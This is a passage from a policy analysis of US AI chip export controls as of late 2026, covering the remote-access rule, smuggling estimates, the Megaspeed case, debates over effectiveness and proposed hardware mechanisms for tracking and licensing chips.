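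Critics in Washington think this policy concedes too much. The Fudan analysis quotes Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who argues that BIS can hardly check where the chips go or what they do once they reach China, and that the sales could substantially increase a rival's computing power. Supporters of sales answer that a complete cut-off would speed up China's efforts to replace American chips, while limited sales of older models could keep it behind. The policy is also inconsistent, because the easier review applies only to users inside China and Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same H200s for a data centre in Japan still faces a presumption of denial, although American officials could probably inspect the chips more easily there.

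In March 2026, news outlets reported that BIS was drafting new worldwide export rules for AI chips that depended on the size of the order. Orders of fewer than 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would have needed only light review. Larger orders would have required advance approval, and a single buyer wanting more than 200,000 would have needed security assurances from its government and matching investment in American AI. Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, thought the rule could help prevent chips from spreading, but he called its requirements too broad and worried that the Trump administration meant to use them as leverage over allies. The Trump administration withdrew the draft about a week after the first reports.

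### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

A company can use a chip without possessing it. In January 2009 BIS said in an opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export law, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese developer that could not import an H100 could therefore rent thousands of them in a third country. Suspicions about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, helped make such rentals a political issue in 2026.

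*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on November 19. It uses "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier rules used "AI", because an executive order changed the government's terminology. BIS issued the rule, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it.

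BIS attached a condition to the chips themselves and left in place its old opinion that renting out a chip is not an export. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips are for a data centre, in any foreign country, that will provide "significant" computing power to a company that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in an embargoed country or Macau. BIS will review applications case by case. The same condition applies after the sale, so a data centre that buys chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company must get a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original export.

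"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. For the H100 the sum is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The threshold is equivalent to 95 of Nvidia's eight-chip H100 servers, which together draw just under one megawatt before cooling. Running at 40% of their peak speed for 90 days, they would do about 2.3 × 10^24 operations. The cluster of 20,000 H100s in the earlier example would do about 26 times as much in the same time. The threshold is therefore well below what developers use for the largest models, although a customer could make up some of the difference by training for longer. Fewer chips are needed to reach the threshold if each is more powerful. At a TPP of 21,000, the January limit for sales to China, about 570 chips are enough.

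A customer could try to stay below the threshold by renting in several places, so the rule counts "linked data centres" together. These are sites whose operators network them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator in Japan rents a Chinese company 400 H100s at each of two sites. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is about 12.6 million and the operator needs a licence. The rule seems to protect less against a customer who rents 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. That customer would have trouble training one large model across the operators' sites, but could easily run many copies of a finished model.

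The rule has no de minimis exemption, so an American chip built into a foreign-made server is still subject to the condition, even if it accounts for only a small share of the server's value.

BIS made one large exception, for "commercial recommender systems", which choose which products or videos to show people. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security than other uses. The exception could matter a great deal to Chinese online shops and social media companies. It also makes the rule harder to enforce, because the same chips can be used to train language models.

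Even without the exception, BIS could not enforce the threshold by observing buildings from outside. A one-megawatt installation is about a tenth of the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect, and it could occupy a corner of a much larger building. BIS must rely mainly on operators to investigate their own customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership, and on the threat of penalties if they do it badly.

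Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these older arrangements "contestable". Operators signed the contracts while BIS's published opinions placed renting outside export law, so a court might have to decide how far the agency can now penalise them.

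The rules also leave a gap for data centres inside the United States. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that a Chinese company may legally build one there and use it from abroad. An export rule is badly suited to stopping this because no chip leaves the country.

### Five more countries

The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the buyer's customers are. BIS considers the risk that chips will be passed on from these countries "higher-than-normal". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter licensing and a worse position in the export control system.

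Companies with American headquarters, or an American ultimate parent, do not need this licence if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian or European competitor. This exemption may be sensible if American companies are easier to supervise, but governments that want their own AI industries are likely to resent it.

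The table applies the rules in force in December 2026 to some typical cases. It leaves aside the exception for recommender systems.

| Destination of the chips | BIS licence |
|---|---|
| A company in China, for chips up to about the level of the H200 sent from the United States | Needed; case-by-case review if the seller meets the conditions |
| A company in China, for more powerful chips | Needed; presumption of denial |
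| A Chinese company's own data centre in Japan | Needed; presumption of denial |
| A Japanese data centre that rents over 12,000,000 TPP to a Chinese company | Needed; case-by-case review |
| A Malaysian company in Malaysia | Needed |
| An American company in Malaysia with no large Chinese tenants | Not needed, but the exporter must report |
| A Japanese company in Japan with no large Chinese tenants | Not needed |

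### What chip factories must check

Controls on finished chips would achieve little if a Chinese company could send its own AI chip design to a factory in Taiwan. The factory may not know who will use the chips or for what. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore requires factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip, designed or marketed for data centres, unless they can show otherwise.

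An April 2026 rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) describes three ways to overcome the presumption: the designer is on an approved list, the packaging company is on an approved list, or the designer is "authorized" because it meets set criteria. To join an approved list, a company must apply to a committee of US officials. Established designers can therefore keep ordering chips with little trouble, while unknown ones face scrutiny.

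The November rule leaves fewer options for designers who are neither approved nor authorised. Their remaining options depend on where the designer and its ultimate parent are based, and BIS has narrowed them for places where AI chips need a licence. The presumption covers advanced logic chips in general, so a firm that designs a processor for another purpose may now have to prove that the processor isn't an AI chip. This is probably the most useful part of the American system for an international limit on chips, because it applies where the chips are made.

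### What the November rule repealed and kept

In the same document, BIS repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. An AI chip made with American technology thus remains under American law wherever it goes, although exports to most destinations do not need a licence. A future administration could restore wider controls by changing the list of destinations, without first extending its jurisdiction.

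The rule could still change because it is an "interim final" rule, which lets an agency act before taking comments. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice. Companies can comment until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the main disputes to include the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites.

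### Chipmaking machines

Since October 2022, the United States has also restricted exports of the best chipmaking machines to China, because China could eventually use them to make replacements for the chips it cannot buy. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended American jurisdiction to more equipment made in other countries.

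The Netherlands and Japan matter more for chipmaking equipment than for finished chips, because ASML is Dutch and Japanese companies make many of the machines that coat, etch and clean silicon wafers. The Dutch government began withholding permission to ship EUV machines to China in 2019, and in 2023 it also required licences for the more advanced of ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its export control list the same year. Both governments acted under their own laws after pressure from the US government.

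The American rules reward this kind of cooperation. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* describes a licence exception called "implemented export controls", which BIS created when it placed worldwide controls on some advanced chipmaking tools and other technologies. Under this exception, exporters don't have to apply for a licence each time they ship to a country that has equivalent controls of its own. This is closer to a multilateral agreement than anything in the rules on finished chips, but there is no treaty behind it, and any of the three governments could change its list alone. Where their lists differ, Chinese factories can buy from the least strict country.

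### China's own controls

China can also restrict things that chipmakers and robot makers need. It dominates the processing of rare earths, metals used in products such as the strong magnets in electric motors. On October 9, 2025, it announced new rare earth export controls that would have covered some goods made outside China with Chinese rare earths or Chinese processing technology. The American foreign direct product rule uses a very similar principle.

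In September 2025 BIS had issued its Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by them. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) reports that the United States then suspended the rule for a year and China suspended its October controls. China also agreed to issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers. The American suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, and Miller & Chevalier expected the rule to return automatically unless trade talks led to another delay.

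This exchange is some evidence that Washington and Beijing can make a deal about technology controls. It also means that a rule with a security purpose can be used to bargain. Miller & Chevalier see a wider trend of the administration using export controls as a tool of foreign policy. Companies and other governments then have less reason to expect any particular control to last.

China has also discouraged purchases of American chips. According to press reports in 2025, its internet regulator told large technology companies to stop ordering certain Nvidia products, and officials told data centres with state funding to use Chinese AI chips. An American licence for the H200 therefore doesn't guarantee a sale. Refusing the chips protects the market for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, but it slows Chinese AI developers who would like to use Nvidia's.

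### Bills before Congress

BIS can withdraw its own rules, as it did with the Diffusion Rule, so some members of Congress want to put controls into statute. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reports that the House of Representatives has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to bring remote access under export control. The November rule now does part of this. A statute would be harder for a later administration to undo and would settle doubts about whether BIS has the power to regulate rented computing.

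Senators have proposals that go beyond the November rule. One would let Congress review licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China. Another would have the Commerce Department track chips to make sure they stay where they are supposed to be. The Chip Security Act, which members introduced in both houses in May 2025, would require controlled chips to include a way to verify their location. The MATCH bill, which concerns chipmaking machines, would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt the American restrictions. It would compel them to do what they now coordinate voluntarily, which might close the gaps between the three lists or make those governments less willing to help.

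The GAIN AI Act is meant to protect American buyers during a chip shortage. It would stop chipmakers from exporting chips with a total processing performance (TPP) above 4,800 until they had met demand in the United States, so it could restrict allies as much as China.

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed both houses by then will lapse.

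## Have the chip export rules worked?

The American chip controls have several aims, and the quality of the evidence on each varies widely. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, names two. One is to keep the most advanced AI training in the United States and its closest allies, and the other is to deny China computing power that would give it a military or strategic advantage. The Trump administration has also used the controls to bargain with China and with countries that want American chips.

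### China's share of the world's computing power

Chinese buyers own about 5.5% of the world's AI chips in the count that Koopmanschap and Barten cited, which excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought another 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That would be about 3% of the world's computing power and a third of China's, bringing China's total share to about 9%. Epoch is 90% confident that the smuggled amount is between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, which would put China's share between 6% and 12% if its other figures are right. Five American companies held 71% at the end of 2025.

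These figures cover only chips inside China. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which American rules generally allowed until November 2026. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) reports that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, was working with a firm called Aolani Cloud to deploy 36,000 B200s there. By Epoch's conversion, that equals roughly 90,000 H100s. Aolani said at the time that it was operating only about $100 million worth of hardware, so most of the chips had probably not arrived.

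Licensed sales could soon matter more than smuggling. American officials had approved sales of more than 879,000 AI chips to China by November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Approval does not guarantee delivery, especially since China discourages its companies from buying the chips. If all the approved chips arrived and most were H200s, they would add more computing power than Epoch's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025.

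### Smuggled chips

CNAS (2023) expected that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. Later estimates are much higher. According to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each one sold. Journalists had found some sellers with dozens of chips a month and others with orders in the thousands, so Grunewald and Fist used wide ranges of 38 to 150 sellers and about 200 to 12,000 chips a year for each. The midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale, about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, give a total of 120,000 chips, which is close to their median.

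Epoch AI used a similar calculation for the Chinese end of the trade and estimated about 700,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 combined. It made a separate estimate for the point where chips leave the legal supply chain. Allegations in indictments and news investigations add up to 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch discounted these for false or exaggerated claims, scaled them up for undetected smuggling, and got about 530,000. The figure of 660,000 combines the two estimates.

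Epoch's estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch assumed about a quarter, with a range from 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents. This isn't independent support for Epoch's number, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate for 2024 and Epoch borrowed much of its grey-market method from CNAS.

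Smuggling probably grew quickly. Epoch's estimate rises from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because smugglers switched to newer, faster chips. Tighter rules also contributed. In April 2025 the United States began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier controls. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved over $1 billion worth of AI chips into China over roughly the next three months.

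Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the computing power on Epoch's list of allegations. The larger case involves servers made by Supermicro, an American company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert such servers to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion worth of hardware went to a front company that passed most of it on. They explicitly trace a smaller amount to China, $510 million worth in April and May 2025.

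### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a company founded in 2023, rents out Nvidia chips that it keeps in Malaysia and Indonesia. Its customers include the Chinese company Alibaba. Those rentals were legal at the time, but American investigators suspect that some of the chips themselves went to China.

The suspicion comes largely from a gap between two chip counts. Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025, according to customs data from a Bloomberg investigation summarised by the Thai newspaper Thairath. Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites covered servers with about 86,000 chips. The other 50,000 or so would equal about 111,000 H100s in computing power. They could also have been in storage, in transit or at sites Nvidia had not catalogued, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. Nvidia said it found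 no evidence of diversion, according to Tom's Hardware.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) confirms a timeline of the Megaspeed case. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

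On November 23, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List. They now need a licence for anything subject to American export law, and BIS will normally refuse. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say any had happened. One of the seven, Apex, is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, which denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips.

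Nobody has publicly proved that Megaspeed sent chips to China, and Bot Mutiny found no report of criminal charges against it. Singapore's prime minister said the country questioned Huang and released her because it had no basis for prosecution, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Singapore is still investigating whether servers declared for Malaysia went elsewhere. Megaspeed says it obeys American export law, and it has hired an American law firm to count its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

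Even if Megaspeed is innocent, the case shows a weakness in the export controls. More than two years after the investigation began, the American government has not said publicly where the chips are. With a system that tracked each chip from the factory, officials could have located them in days.

### What BIS can police

Even when local authorities help BIS to inspect a foreign data centre, smugglers can fool the inspectors. Gregory Allen, of the Washington think tank CSIS, testified to Congress that smugglers who learned of a coming inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and stuck them on other machines. Nvidia sells mostly through distributors and server makers, so BIS often has to follow a chip through several companies in several countries.

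The profits are large enough to attract people with the means to take risks. In one case on Epoch's list, a seller allegedly got $103 million for about $50 million worth of chips. The Justice Department reports that it has charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, and that export-control fines have risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration. The fines are a poor measure of success against smuggling because they cover all kinds of export cases, such as Applied Materials' settlement over chipmaking equipment.

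The export rules could be enforced better without China's help. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that the government certify chip distributors and require them to ship through approved companies, which would use digital shipping records and report to BIS. This would make it harder for a front company to buy a thousand servers and forward them, but it would do less to stop a genuine data centre from later selling its chips.

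BIS also depends on countries that earn money from the trade. Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and that Malaysia had set up a task force to tighten its rules. Malaysia and Singapore were investigating suspected chip diversion in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. Both countries are cooperating, but each enforces its own law, which may not forbid everything that American law does.

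### The lead in AI models

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the difference in computing power would suggest. In November 2026 a group of US senators cited estimates that China's most advanced AI was six to nine months behind. Such estimates can only compare models that outsiders can test, so they would miss any stronger models that companies keep private.

Egan cites research finding that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would have to wait a little over two years for better algorithms to make up the difference. China has roughly a tenth of the world's computing power, but its reported lag is only about a third that long.

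One likely reason for this is that a country's total number of chips is a poor guide to how many its best company uses for its best model. One firm may concentrate its chips on a single training run while others spread theirs over many customers. Another likely reason is that copying takes fewer resources than inventing. Chinese developers can train a model on the outputs of an American one (called distillation) and can read published research. Egan notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek was widely believed to have drawn on OpenAI's know-how for its R1 model, which appeared a little over four months after OpenAI's o1 and performed about as well.

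In July 2025 Egan expected the gap to widen as the controls took effect. Six to nine months is longer than four, which fits Egan's forecast, but the comparison is weak because one figure is the delay between two particular models and the other is a general estimate by different people. At most, we can conclude that the controls have not stopped China from following closely and may have stopped it from catching up.

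This half-year lead could matter enormously if AI soon begins to speed up its own development, but it gives governments only a short time to prepare for the spread of a dangerous ability. The chip shortage probably also limits how many people and AI agents can use Chinese models at once, which comparisons of the best models don't measure.

### Chinese military AI

The effect on China's armed forces is the hardest to judge. BIS justified its November 2026 restrictions on rented chips by warning that remote access could support military programmes, cyber operations and weapons development. That warning isn't evidence that earlier controls slowed any of these activities.

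The export rules may not have slowed China's military use of AI much. Armies can run many useful AI systems on a few hundred chips, and one grey-market seller told *The New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. If the Chinese government wanted a small cluster for a secret project, it could probably get one before anyone else in China. It could also use Chinese-made chips, which may be slower or less convenient but are good enough for many tasks. The rules are more likely to hold back military projects that need a very large training run or huge numbers of AI agents working at once.

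A Chinese military project that stalled for lack of chips would be evidence that the export controls have worked. Intelligence agencies may know of one, but they have little reason to publish it. Until they do, claims that the controls have slowed the Chinese military rest mainly on the assumption that less computing power for the whole country means less for the military.

### Can China replace American chips?

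Egan warns that the controls could push China to build a chip industry beyond American reach, which would end the American veto.

Chinese factories have not come close to that yet. According to Epoch, China had acquired about 1.1 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. Imported Nvidia H20s made up about 220,000 of these, so Chinese-made chips accounted for at most about 900,000, or about 4% of the world's computing power. The true figure is probably well below this because China had also legally imported other Nvidia chips.

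High-bandwidth memory may limit Chinese AI chip production in 2026 as much as processors do. None of the three firms that make this memory is Chinese. A Chinese chipmaker can use up old stocks, buy from smugglers or wait for a domestic supplier to learn to make it. A forecast based only on how many processors Huawei can get made would be too high if the memory ran out first.

### Holding China back or pushing it forward

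The best evidence for the view that controls hold China back comes from Chinese companies. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Buyers have paid smugglers 1.5 to 2 times the normal price for Nvidia hardware, and ByteDance has gone to Malaysia for chips it could not bring into China. None of them would do this if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful. Controls on chipmaking machines also make it slow and expensive for Chinese factories to improve. The experiments that lead to better algorithms need computing power too, so a shortage now could leave China further behind later.

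Critics can accept most of this and still argue that the controls backfire. They say a ban on Nvidia's best chips gives Huawei customers that it could not have won in open competition. Those customers' orders pay for better chips, and their engineers fix the software problems that made people prefer Nvidia. Egan reports that China is putting close to $100 billion into chips through a state investment fund. American firms lose income from a market that bought almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips between their introduction in 2024 and the April 2025 restriction. The controls have also led some American allies to want computing power that Washington cannot cut off.

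The export controls cannot be the only cause of China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips. China founded its chip fund in 2014, years before the United States restricted AI chips. And when the United States let Nvidia sell the H20 again in July 2025, China restricted imports of it. At least by then, Chinese officials wanted to protect their domestic market even when American chips were available. Someone who blames the controls could still argue that officials wanted this because of the earlier bans.

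Both claims can be true if the controls slow China for some years but strengthen its chip industry in the longer term. The claims also apply to different controls. A ban on finished chips creates demand for Chinese replacements, while a ban on chipmaking machines makes those replacements harder to produce. Someone who believes the chip ban helps Huawei has a reason to support selling China more chips, but not better machines.

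Grey-market prices are one way to test who is right. If Chinese chips become good replacements, buyers will stop paying a large premium for smuggled Nvidia hardware even though the ban remains. If the premium lasts, the controls are still having an effect. Prices also rise when chips are scarce everywhere, so the test should compare prices in China with prices elsewhere.

The H200 licences offer another test. If Chinese companies buy H200s in large numbers and order fewer chips from Huawei, the earlier ban had been helping Huawei. If Beijing keeps them from buying, as it did with the H20, relaxing the American rules will do little to slow China's industry. The argument for selling would then be much weaker, though the argument about lost income would remain.

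### Bargaining power

The controls have given the United States more leverage over other countries than over China. The United Arab Emirates accepted security conditions to get chips, and in May 2025 it reached a deal that Egan says would let it import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. It had no other supplier of comparable quality and could not easily retaliate against the United States.

China can retaliate against American restrictions. It responded to one American rule with controls on rare earths, and the two governments then suspended both measures. In June 2026, after the United States added more Chinese firms to a list of companies it links to China's military, China banned exports of dual-use goods to ten American organisations. Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) names MP Materials and USA Rare Earth among them. That dispute was not about AI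 chips, but it gives American officials a reason to expect a response when they tighten the chip rules.

Fear of China's response may already have weakened enforcement. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Tang reports that President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the United States gave up some control over chips to protect a trade truce. Using the controls to bargain generally creates this problem, because they are useful in negotiations only if the United States is willing to relax them, and each time it does, China gets computing power that the other two aims of the controls require keeping from it.

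### Weak enforcement and missing consent

A worldwide system of limits could correct some of these failures and would remove the cause of others. Enforcement is weak because nobody checks every chip after its first sale, distributors sell to front companies, and inspectors trust serial numbers that can be copied. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new AI chip from the factory through packaging to a monitored data centre. The United States and its allies could do much of this now because they host most of the factories, and the tracking would help even without China's agreement.

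Other failures come from acting without China's consent. Selling restricted American chips is legal in China, so the police have no reason to close the more than 70 distributors that *The Wall Street Journal* found on online marketplaces in 2024. American officials cannot count the chips inside Chinese data centres or limit how many Huawei makes, and China can retaliate when they try to tighten the rules. More money for BIS would not change any of this. If China joined a treaty, its own government would have to outlaw the trade and admit inspectors.

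Chinese companies would still have reasons to cheat under a treaty. If it froze China at a tenth of the world's computing power, they would be as short of chips as they are now, and Chinese officials might be slow to prosecute them. The smuggled chips already in China would be a problem from the first day. By Epoch's median estimate, there were enough at the end of 2025 to fill 33 clusters of 20,000 H100s, and their owners have spent years learning how to keep them out of official records.

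## What can be enforced inside the chip?

Smugglers have fooled American inspectors by sticking copied serial numbers on other servers. A manufacturer can give a chip an identity that is much harder to copy by building in a secret number, called a private key. The chip uses this key to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a message came from that chip and that nobody has altered it, but can't use the public key to forge a signature. Nvidia's H100 already has such a private key fused into it, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to govern AI hardware.

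Most proposed hardware-enabled mechanisms (features of a chip or server that report or limit its use) depend on signatures like these. Some only let an owner prove a fact, such as which country a chip is in, and leave the response to people. Others slow or stop the chip when its use breaks a rule. The political arguments are mostly about stopping chips, although tracking alone has also caused trouble.

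### Location from signal delay

To check a chip's location, a landmark (a trusted server at a known place) sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the landmark measures how long the reply took. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't prepare a reply in advance.

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 km per millisecond. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to go from the landmark to the chip and back, it has travelled at most 3,000 km, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. For example, if a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia replies to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km from Singapore.

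A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network busy. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip look more distant, but cannot make it look closer. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely take a straight path, so the true distance is usually well below the limit. The method is harder to use near a border. Showing that a chip in Taiwan is not on the Chinese mainland would require a reply within about a millisecond, so the landmark would have to be close to the data centre.

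Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Megaspeed alone imported Nvidia chips worth thousands of times as much. The check locates the signing key, not the chip itself, so it is only as reliable as the chip's protection of that key. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) also describes a more private version, in which the chip times the landmark's replies itself, without revealing its identity, and reports only that it is inside the permitted area.

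*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a July report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists delay checks among the methods governments could use within about a year. Their main weakness is the period before installation, when a chip in a crate or warehouse is switched off and cannot reply. Front companies divert servers at this stage, and a delay check would reveal the diversion only when the chips failed to appear where the buyer had promised to install them.

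Avellar therefore suggests using delay checks first, then a video walk-through or a visit if something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit, but a smuggler could stage it or generate it with AI. BIS has too little money and outdated technology, so exporters or independent auditors might have to do much of the checking. The United States does not yet have a system for accrediting such auditors. Someone would also have to investigate each alarm, since these methods detect violations but do not stop them.

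### Licences that expire

A chip could also be made to work only while it has a valid licence. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a design that needs no internet connection:

1. The owner sends the chip's ID to the regulator, by email if necessary.
2. The regulator returns a small file containing the chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs the file with its own private key.
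3. The chip checks the signature against a public key in its firmware, the built-in software that starts it up. It also checks that the licence is for this chip and has a higher number than any it has used before.
4. The chip adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down as the chip runs.
5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops until it gets another valid licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second would use them up in about a week:

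10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 590,000 seconds

A regulator who discovered that chips were missing could stop issuing licences for them, and the chips would soon stop working.

Short licences let a regulator react quickly, but the chip must permanently record each one so that the owner can't use it twice. The safest place for the record is a set of fuses, which a chip can blow but never restore. Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each weekly licence used one fuse, 100 fuses would last less than two years. The regulator would have to issue longer licences, or the chip would have to request fresh permission each time it started. Owners might also save up licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. To prevent this, the regulator could demand signed proof that a chip had used its earlier licences before granting more.

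Petrie estimated in 2024 that firmware-based licensing could reach chips within a year, including H100s already sold, because Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 has the necessary security features. This is compatible with Ansari's ratings from two years later, which list licences built on existing security features as a near-term possibility and licences that could withstand a hostile government as a research problem.

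Ansari also describes a sturdier design by Petrie, with thousands of tiny off-switches spread across the chip. Each switch would control an essential piece of circuitry and need its own authorisation. Ten thousand switches of about 40,000 transistors each would take up 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that such small switches would have room for good protection against tampering.

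### Limits on links between chips

Chips training a large model must exchange results constantly, while a small group of chips can run a finished model by itself. A limit on the links between chips would therefore restrict training more than running finished models. Chips in an authorised group could communicate with each other at full speed, but the hardware would hold their traffic with any chip outside the group to less than 1 gigabyte per second, compared with the up to 900 gigabytes per second that an H100's links to its neighbours carry. The government or company that authorised the groups would control how large a cluster anyone could build, without knowing what the owner was computing.

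Progress in training methods has weakened this idea. Developers have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) using computers on different continents connected at ordinary internet speeds. In one case, the computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Those models are small compared with the leading ones, and such methods may never produce models as large. But Ansari found no published analysis of what speed limit would block the largest training runs and still permit other scientific computing, and rates limits built into the chip as speculative. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also questions their long-term value, although it recommends pursuing fixed groups of chips and offline licences while researchers develop something better.

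### Counting what the chips do

Clock cycles measure how long a chip has run but not what it did. Enforcing a rule about training runs requires counting the total FLOP across thousands of chips. The H100 already has counters for its operations, memory use and link traffic. Ansari considers these counters the cheapest basis for a meter but also the weakest, because Nvidia designed them to find faults and firmware can access them.

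Petrie and colleagues propose attaching a signed receipt to each intermediate result. Suppose three chips use 2, 3 and 4 × 10^20 FLOP to produce results that another chip combines. The combined result gets a receipt for 9 × 10^20 FLOP plus the FLOP used to combine them. When training ends, the developer can use the final receipt to prove that the model took less than, for example, 10^25 FLOP, without revealing the exact number. To prove that it had not secretly trained a larger model, the developer would produce receipts for everything its chips did, including their idle time, and show that these added up to the full capacity of its data centres.

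One unsolved problem is how to count the computing power used to produce training data. In distillation, for example, a new model's receipts may not include the computing power that an older model used to produce the training text. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably solvable. Until someone solves it, a developer could make a model appear to have taken much less computing power than it did.

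### Signed reports and Nvidia's software

A chip can sign reports on its condition as well as its work, using a secure part of the processor that the computer's other software cannot alter. In December 2025, Nvidia announced an optional service, now called Fleet Intelligence, that helps data centres monitor their chips' temperature, power use and faults. It can also estimate the chips' location from how long they take to communicate with Nvidia's servers, TechInformed reports, citing Reuters.

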